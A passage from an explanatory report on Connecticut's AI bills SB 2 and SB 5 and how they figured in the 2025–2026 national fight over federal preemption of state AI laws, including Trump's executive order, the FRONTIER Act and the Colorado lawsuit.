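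- **Data privacy.** He was right about profiling, but most of Connecticut's privacy act would have remained enforceable.
- **Deepfake revenge porn.** This was the weakest item. The House text spared laws with criminal penalties, and if Cruz's version did the same, Connecticut could still have prosecuted the offense that its new state budget created.

After the Senate struck the moratorium on July 1, Maroney compared state AI rules to "a neighborhood watch for computer programs". Connecticut Senate Democrats quoted him as saying that "our laws prevent AI from treating people unfairly", whether they are looking for work, applying for a loan or using government services. That was true of government services, because Connecticut already required its agencies to check AI systems for unlawful discrimination. SB 2 had failed, so the state had only its general civil rights laws for jobs and loans,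 but the Senate vote left it free to try again.

### The executive order

The Trump administration kept looking for another way to stop state AI laws. After a draft executive order targeting those laws leaked, Maroney said on November 21 that it was "outrageous" for the federal government to keep the state from defending its residents online, and he promised a new AI bill for the coming session (Connecticut Senate Democrats, *Senator Maroney Opposes Trump's Draft Order Targeting State AI Laws*, 2025). In December, Republicans in Congress tried and failed to add preemption to the annual defense bill (Connecticut Public, 2025).

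Trump signed the order on December 11. It directed federal agencies to take steps that could lead to lawsuits against states, new readings of existing federal statutes and conditions on federal funds but, as the law firm Baker Botts explains, it did not itself invalidate any state law. The Justice Department set up a task force in January 2026 to bring the lawsuits. The Commerce Department had until March 11 to identify "onerous" state laws.

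The next day Maroney joined Martin Looney and Bob Duff, the two leading Democrats in the state Senate, in a statement titled *Maroney, Looney & Duff Oppose Trump Executive Order to Block State AI Regulations* (Connecticut Senate Democrats, 2025). Maroney argued that people would not get the full benefit of AI until most of them felt safe using it. He was responding to Lamont's fear for innovation as much as to Trump. Duff said that "Executive orders are not law" and predicted that the order would end up in court.

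Maroney told Whitford (2025), in *Trump order against US state AI laws leaves opening for pushback*, that he had met that day with "a couple dozen state legislators" who all planned to go ahead with their bills. He told Pluribus News that the order "doesn't change my plans" for a bill on transparency and chatbots (*States push back on Trump AI executive order*). Eng (2025) reports in *CT state legislators sign multistate letter condemning Trump order on artificial intelligence* that by the end of the month, 84 legislators from 25 states, including Maroney and Duff, had signed a bipartisan letter condemning the order.

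The order's first major target was Colorado, whose law resembles the version of SB 2 that Maroney gave up. The AI company xAI sued to block the law on April 9, 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit on April 24. The department argued that the law itself compels and authorizes discrimination based on race, sex and other protected characteristics, according to the law firm Barnes & Thornburg. Three days later, the court suspended enforcement at the parties' joint request, according to the compliance company Secure Privacy. The court did not decide whether the law was constitutional. If Connecticut had enacted the April 2025 text, the state would have been an obvious candidate for a similar suit.

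The order appears to remain in effect in December 2026. US Senator Chris Murphy of Connecticut joined Brian Schatz of Hawaii in introducing a bill to repeal it, according to Murphy's office, but Congress has not passed the bill. The order has not stopped states from regulating AI. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that state regulation was increasing, and Connecticut enacted its own AI law that month.

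### The Great American AI Act

In June 2026 state legislators faced a proposal that was harder to dismiss because it included federal rules. Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on June 4. For three years it would have preempted state laws "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. Bullock (2026) explains in *Congress Should Do Something* that "development" meant what a developer does before releasing a model, such as training it and deciding whether it is safe enough to release. The draft would have exempted laws that apply generally and laws on what happens after release, though the second exemption was unclear.

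In return, companies building the most advanced models would have had to publish their safety plans, report serious incidents and submit to independent audits. Bullock considered this the best federal framework yet proposed for such models, but he opposed the draft because its preemption extended too far beyond the risks it addressed.

A group of 203 legislators from 42 states asked Congress on June 16 to reject the preemption provision. Michael Moore, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Louis Blessing, an Ohio Republican, led the effort, according to the Office of State Sen. Michael Moore's *203 Legislators Announce Opposition to Proposed AI Regulation Moratorium Policy* (2026). The text, which Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published, shows that the 2025 coalition lasted. Guffey, Larson and Harper signed it, as did six of the eight legislators from the joint letter, counting Kristin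 Bahner of Minnesota, whom the list places in Maine.

Maroney signed with six other Connecticut legislators, including Stephen Harding and Paul Cicarella, two Republican senators who had voted for the amended SB 2. Harding's signature is more surprising because a year earlier he had said that AI regulation was better left to the federal government. He sided with the states even though this federal bill contained actual rules, but wanting Congress to act is consistent with objecting to a particular bill.

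The signers repeated the central argument of 2025, that Congress would override state laws "without implementing a federal framework to replace current state protections". This time the argument was only partly true, because the draft contained a framework for catastrophic risks but no substitute for the state protections that the letter listed, including rules against developing AI in a way that discriminates against workers or homebuyers. The signers also predicted that technology companies would use the provision in court against laws that Congress had not meant to block.

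The draft would have restricted a bill like SB 2 much less than the moratorium would have. Connecticut could probably have enforced an employer's duty to notify a job applicant and explain a rejection, because that duty concerns the use of a finished system. The developer's duties in the April 2025 text were more vulnerable to preemption, particularly if they required work on bias before release.

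Instead of introducing the draft, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a successor, the FRONTIER Act, on July 23 with four cosponsors from both parties. Trahan's office says the act preempts state law only on the catastrophic risks that the federal rules address, leaving child safety, privacy, consumer protection and government procurement to the states. That meets much of the legislators' objection to the draft's preemption, which Bullock and the advocacy group Public Knowledge had also opposed. The House sent the bill to two committees the day it was introduced, the last action recorded in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

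## Connecticut as an example in the national argument over preemption

Connecticut was a minor example in the national argument over preemption. People who wanted Congress to override state AI laws talked mostly about California, New York and Colorado, and their opponents also discussed Colorado more than Connecticut. SB 2 hardly came up, probably because a failed bill in a small state had not burdened companies or protected anyone. Both sides made more use of the multistate working group, which Maroney chaired, and supporters of preemption also quoted Lamont's remark about a patchwork. A national trade association did cite SB 2 by name in 2026, when it was trying to stop Connecticut from passing a successor bill.

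### A group meant to prevent a patchwork

Maroney created the working group to avoid the inconsistent state laws that supporters of preemption later described as a problem. He announced his plans for it in May 2023, according to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*. Axios' *California leads the country in AI regulation* (2023) reported that by that October, about 90 legislators and staff members from roughly 30 states were meeting every two weeks to write a template for AI bills. The template was to include common definitions that any state could start from. If every state meant the same thing by "high-risk", a company could classify its software once instead of separately for each state. IAPP's *What's next for US state-level AI legislation* quotes Maroney telling a conference audience that aligned definitions would hopefully make the laws "a little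 easier for you guys to comply with".

The 2024 version of SB 2 came partly out of this work, according to Bloomberg Law's *Connecticut Lawmaker Gains Prominence as States Grapple With AI* (2024). In NewDEAL Leaders' *State Senator James Maroney Assembles AI Regulation Consortium*, Maroney said the group hoped more than a dozen states would pass bills following its guidelines in their next sessions. Only Colorado enacted a comprehensive law of this kind. The law's sponsor, Robert Rodriguez, sat on the group's steering committee.

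The group could not make states agree. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Multistate AI Policymaker Working Group*, it did not aim to advance particular bills, and a model bill from one member did not imply endorsement by the others. The forum, a think tank that had organized the meetings, stopped coordinating them in February 2025. Two months earlier, 62 lawmakers from 32 states, including Maroney and four other Connecticut Democrats, had signed an open letter promising draft models for the 2025 sessions. The letter, IAPP's *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, acknowledged that "legislation may differ across states".

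### Frazier and Thierer's case against the group's bills

Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute saw the group as part of the problem. In *1,000 AI Bills* (2025), published two days before House Republicans released the moratorium, they argued that the leading state bills on algorithmic discrimination, which they said the group had coordinated, would treat new AI products as guilty until proven innocent. They objected to open-ended terms such as "consequential decisions", "substantial factors", "reasonable care" and "high-risk", and to conflicting definitions of developers, deployers and distributors.

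Frazier and Thierer never mentioned Connecticut, but the April text of SB 2 closely matches their description and used all four of those terms. They also quoted state lawmakers on "the probability of congressional inaction", a phrase from the open letter that Maroney had signed.

Vagueness is a separate complaint from conflict, and it is only partly fair to SB 2. Nobody could have known in advance exactly what "reasonable care" required of a company selling hiring software. But the April text presumed that a company had used reasonable care if it carried out the duties the bill listed, so a cautious company had a fairly clear, though expensive, way to comply.

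The working group is evidence against Frazier and Thierer on conflict, since its members were trying to use the same words. But attorneys general and courts in different states can interpret the same words differently, and each legislature can change a shared template before passing it. Five days after the article appeared, Maroney gave up the duty of reasonable care to win votes, while Colorado's law still contained it. Even two states that had started from the same template would have ended up with different rules. Companies could have managed that difference fairly easily, because one prepared for Colorado's heavier duties would already have done much of what Connecticut's bill required. Differences could be harder to manage if legislators added duties instead of removing them.

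Connecticut's own definitions were inconsistent too. In 2026 CTA, a consumer technology trade group, complained that Maroney's next bill defined "artificial intelligence system" differently between sections.

Frazier and Thierer wanted Congress to set a uniform national standard or pause new state AI rules for a "learning period". The House moratorium went further than the pause they described, because it would also have suspended AI laws that states had already passed. In their joint letter of May 14, the state legislators criticized the lack of a national standard.

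### Lamont's words in Congress

Thierer brought Lamont into the national argument on September 18, 2025, two and a half months after the moratorium failed, in testimony before a House Judiciary subcommittee. *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”* (Thierer, 2025) quotes three Democratic governors who worried about differing state rules: Jared Polis of Colorado, Lamont, and Kathy Hochul of New York. Thierer presented Lamont's "patchwork quilt" remark as a concern like Polis's and said the moratorium's failure had opened the way to the patchwork all three feared.

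Thierer quoted Lamont accurately but left out the context. His footnote cites CT Mirror's report on the passage of SB 2, in which Lamont was explaining why he disliked a bill in his own legislature, which he could veto. Polis had gone much further. He had asked Congress to preempt state AI laws, including the one he had signed, and had endorsed a moratorium in May 2025, but Lamont appears never to have done so.

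Thierer's use of Lamont does support the narrower point that fear of a patchwork extended beyond Republicans and technology companies to a Democratic governor with business experience. But someone who thinks a state should not pass a certain law may still want the state to make that decision. Lamont's threat was also a reason to doubt that Congress needed to intervene, since he was already stopping the bill.

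The legislation Thierer recommended would have affected the April version of SB 2 more directly. He wanted Congress to preempt state requirements for AI audits and impact assessments, while letting states punish discrimination under general laws after it happened. He also proposed that federal standards bodies run a working group to develop common definitions, similar to what Maroney had been attempting among the states. But Thierer's plan also included federal preemption, so states could not have kept their own rules on the preempted subjects if the talks failed.

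California received much more attention than Connecticut that day. The question in the hearing's full title was whether the country would have a nationwide strategy or "Californication". Thierer counted almost 50 AI bills pending in California and more than 130 in New York, and warned that those two states could set policy for everyone. Connecticut is too small to support that argument. A company might redesign a product for California's customers, but it could more easily treat Connecticut as a special case or stop offering some products there.

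### The attorneys general and the Carnegie study

Supporters of preemption could quote Connecticut's governor, but its attorney general, William Tong, opposed the moratorium. On June 23, 2025, Tong, the attorneys general of California, Delaware, New Jersey, Oregon and Vermont, and the head of California's privacy regulator asked the US Senate to drop it. Their letter, the California Privacy Protection Agency's *Proposed Budget Reconciliation Bill* (2025), called concerns about a patchwork "overstated" because states copy and build on one another's laws.

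The signers' main evidence was privacy law. Nearly 20 states had followed California in passing comprehensive privacy acts, which the signers called "remarkably consistent", and regulators from seven states had formed a group to discuss them. Connecticut has one of these acts, so it was a minor part of the evidence. The signers did not mention SB 2 and used Colorado's law as their example of a state AI law.

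Privacy is a reasonable comparison because state privacy laws also define classes of companies and give consumers rights against them. They show that states can keep their laws similar without Congress, but not that states would do so for AI, where Colorado had the only comprehensive law. The signers also enforced the laws they were defending, so they had an interest in keeping them. Attorneys general from 36 jurisdictions, including Connecticut and Republican-led states such as Kansas and Mississippi, later signed another letter against broad preemption, according to the National Association of Attorneys General.

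Two researchers at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, made a stronger version of the argument. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) looked at how Congress had handled earlier technologies, including aviation, nuclear power and genetically modified food. The researchers found that Congress usually set a federal rule in place of the state laws it preempted, and that when it acted against a single outlier state, that state's rule was both flawed and likely to become the national standard.

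Colorado met only part of this test. Its law was unusually broad and open to reasonable criticism, but other states had "so far declined to follow suit". Virginia's governor had vetoed a similar bill, and Texas had narrowed one heavily before passing it. Most of the 107 AI laws that states passed in 2024 covered specific uses, such as sexual deepfakes and political advertising. Fu and Phillips-Robins concluded that universal preemption was probably unnecessary for now, though they favored some federal rules for developing advanced models.

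The study discusses the Virginia and Texas bills but does not mention SB 2, which would have fit well beside them. Connecticut appears in the study only because of a law on labeling genetically modified food.

### Two readings of SB 2's failure

SB 2 died in a state with a Democratic governor and Democratic majorities in both chambers. An opponent of preemption can reasonably say that if Connecticut would not pass a broad AI law, Congress had little reason to fear dozens of them. Legislators, governors and local businesses were already weighing the costs, and bills that seemed too burdensome were narrowed or failed.

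Events in Colorado later supported this view. The state delayed its 2024 law, then replaced it on May 14, 2026, before it took effect. Wiley's *Connecticut Enacts AI Framework While Colorado Scales Back Landmark AI Law* (2026), a law firm's summary, says the new law dropped the risk management programs, the annual impact assessments and the broad duty of care, but kept notices, explanations, corrections and human review. The Connecticut Senate had made much the same cuts to SB 2 exactly one year earlier. The federal lawsuit may have led Colorado to act sooner, but its leaders had been considering changes well before the Justice Department joined the case.

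Supporters of preemption can answer that a bill costs companies money before it becomes law. SB 2 passed the Senate in two successive years and lost its most important sections only hours before the 2025 vote. A company planning to sell hiring software in Connecticut that spring could not tell whether the state would soon require an annual assessment, a notice or nothing. It might have paid lawyers to follow the bill or delayed the product. Lamont's veto threat only partly reduced the uncertainty, since he could change his mind or leave office.

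The Carnegie study's account of food labeling gives this answer some historical support. In 2016 Congress overrode Vermont's labeling law less than a month after it took effect, when no other state had such a law in force. Congress was reacting partly to the labeling bills or ballot measures pending in about half the states, which food companies feared would pass.

Tracking SB 2 probably did cost companies something, but surely much less than complying with it would have. If the concern is a patchwork of broad state AI discrimination laws, SB 2's failure is better evidence that states were avoiding that patchwork than that Congress had to stop it.

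Connecticut's example is weaker evidence that states were choosing well. Lamont and Ritter objected partly because Connecticut was small and would be acting early. If every small state waits for the others, a useful rule can fail for the same reason as a bad one. An earlier Connecticut law on food labeling avoided this problem because it was to take effect only if enough other states passed similar laws. SB 2 had a fixed starting date.

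### NetChoice's advice to wait

When Maroney's SB 5 came up in 2026, Connecticut legislators again had to decide whether to wait for federal action. In testimony dated March 3, NetChoice (2026), a trade association of online businesses, asked them to hold off until "the contours of the federal framework are clear". Patrick Hedger, NetChoice's policy director, cited Trump's December order and warned that Connecticut and its businesses might spend heavily on rules that Congress or the courts would soon overturn.

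Hedger also used SB 2 as an example. "Connecticut has been here before," he wrote, recalling that the Senate had substantially amended the 2025 bill after Lamont's administration raised concerns about a state-by-state patchwork. His account was true but omitted that Maroney made the deepest cuts to the bill in his deal with Senate Republicans. Hedger also did not mention that the bill had died, although that fact would have helped his case.

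He argued more convincingly that differing laws are hardest on small companies, which cannot afford a lawyer for every state. But he wrote that many state duties "directly conflict" without giving an example of two that a company could not obey at once. One of the laws he listed was Colorado's, which had not taken effect. To show that existing law was enough, he relied heavily on an advisory by Tong, who supported much of what was in SB 5. The advisory did show that antidiscrimination law already covered AI in hiring, but a rejected applicant still had no general right to learn that an employer had used AI.

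The legislature passed SB 5 anyway. On May 6 NetChoice (2026) asked Lamont to veto it, repeating the passage about SB 2 almost word for word but changing "the Lamont administration" to "your administration". Lamont signed the bill on May 27, according to the official history in the Connecticut General Assembly's *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (2026), although some law firms give the date as May 29. The public ceremony took place on June 2.

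### What the act kept from SB 2

The new law, Public Act 26-15, contains much less of SB 2 than its reputation as a comprehensive AI law suggests. Its rules on automated decisions cover only employment, not loans, housing or the other services in SB 2. For a job applicant, the three texts compare as follows:

| Employer's duty | SB 2, April 2025 | SB 2 as the Senate passed it | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|---|
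| Use reasonable care to prevent discrimination | Yes | No | No |
| Assess the software's impact every year | Yes | No | No |
| Tell applicants in advance about the software | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Explain a rejection | Yes | Yes | No |
| Allow some corrections and appeals | Yes | Yes | Apparently not |

An early version of SB 5 would have required employers to give a "high-level statement" of the reasons for an adverse decision. Maroney told Pluribus News that the governor's office had asked him to remove the requirement (*Connecticut legislators pass sweeping AI bill*). Under the act, rejected applicants will know that software helped to judge them, but employers do not have to tell them why they were rejected. The employment rules, including the notice requirement, apply only to systems deployed on or after October 1, 2027, according to Holland & Knight's *Connecticut Enacts Comprehensive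 AI Legislation* (2026).

Maroney recovered a little of what he had given up in 2025. Developers that sell hiring software must give employers the information they need to comply, or take on those duties by contract. Companies with large public systems for generating images, audio or video must mark the output as synthetic. Employers cannot defend against a discrimination complaint merely by pointing out that they used an automated system.

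The AI Academy, the sandbox and the disclosure of AI-related layoffs also carried over from SB 2. Much of the rest is new. Companion chatbots must respond to signs that a user may self-harm, and social media companies need a parent's consent before showing minors feeds chosen by an algorithm. Employees of companies that build the most advanced AI models are protected if they report catastrophic risks.

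### Why Lamont signed

In a statement published by the State of Connecticut, Lamont said that the state could "no longer wait for Washington, D.C. to do the right thing." This was nearly the opposite of NetChoice's advice. WSHU's *CT passes new AI law adding regulations on chatbots, social media* (2026) reports that he had come to see how little the federal government and the social media companies were doing.

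Federal inaction cannot be the whole explanation, because Congress had not regulated AI in 2025 either. The bigger change was in the bill, to which Maroney had added large parts of two bills that Lamont had requested, including the sandbox and the rules on children's use of social media and chatbots. CT Mirror observed that the governor was now willing to tie his own legislation to Maroney's. When Lamont said it was time for the states to act, he mainly meant tools that give parents more control. He had not accepted the duties to prevent discrimination that he opposed in 2024 and 2025, and the act did not contain them.

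Republicans in the state House had also become less willing to wait. Joe Hoxha of Bristol said he did not want to wait for the federal government, the state government, regulators or the free market. Other Republicans said the bill now addressed their concerns about small businesses.

Connecticut Democrats used SB 5 to argue against preemption even before the bill passed. In a March release, Connecticut Senate Democrats (2026) cited it while opposing the KIDS Act, a bill in Congress that would have overridden state laws on children's online safety. SB 5 was more useful than SB 2 for that argument because it covered the same subject as the federal bill.

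### The risk of a federal challenge

As of December 2026, the Justice Department does not appear to have challenged the Connecticut act. When Pluribus News asked Maroney about NetChoice's warning, he said that Connecticut was already a target because people saw it as a Democratic state, and that he did not think the bill made it a bigger one.

He may have been right, because the federal government first targeted a quite different law. The Justice Department's intervention against Colorado in April was apparently its first attempt to invalidate a state AI law under Trump's order, according to Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* (2026). Colorado's was also the only state AI law the order named, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) noted. The department attacked Colorado's duties to prevent algorithmic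 discrimination, which have no counterpart in the Connecticut act. The White House has also said it would not target state laws protecting consumers and children, according to ABC News, and much of the Connecticut act is about children.

The lack of a lawsuit is still weak evidence that the act is safe from legal challenge. Its main provisions began to take effect only in October 2026, the chatbot rules start in January 2027, and the social media rules start in January 2028. Companies may also sue on their own. NetChoice sued Minnesota in the spring of 2026 over a law requiring warning labels on social media, arguing that it compelled speech in violation of the First Amendment. Connecticut's act requires a similar warning, and NetChoice raised the same objection when it asked Lamont for a veto.
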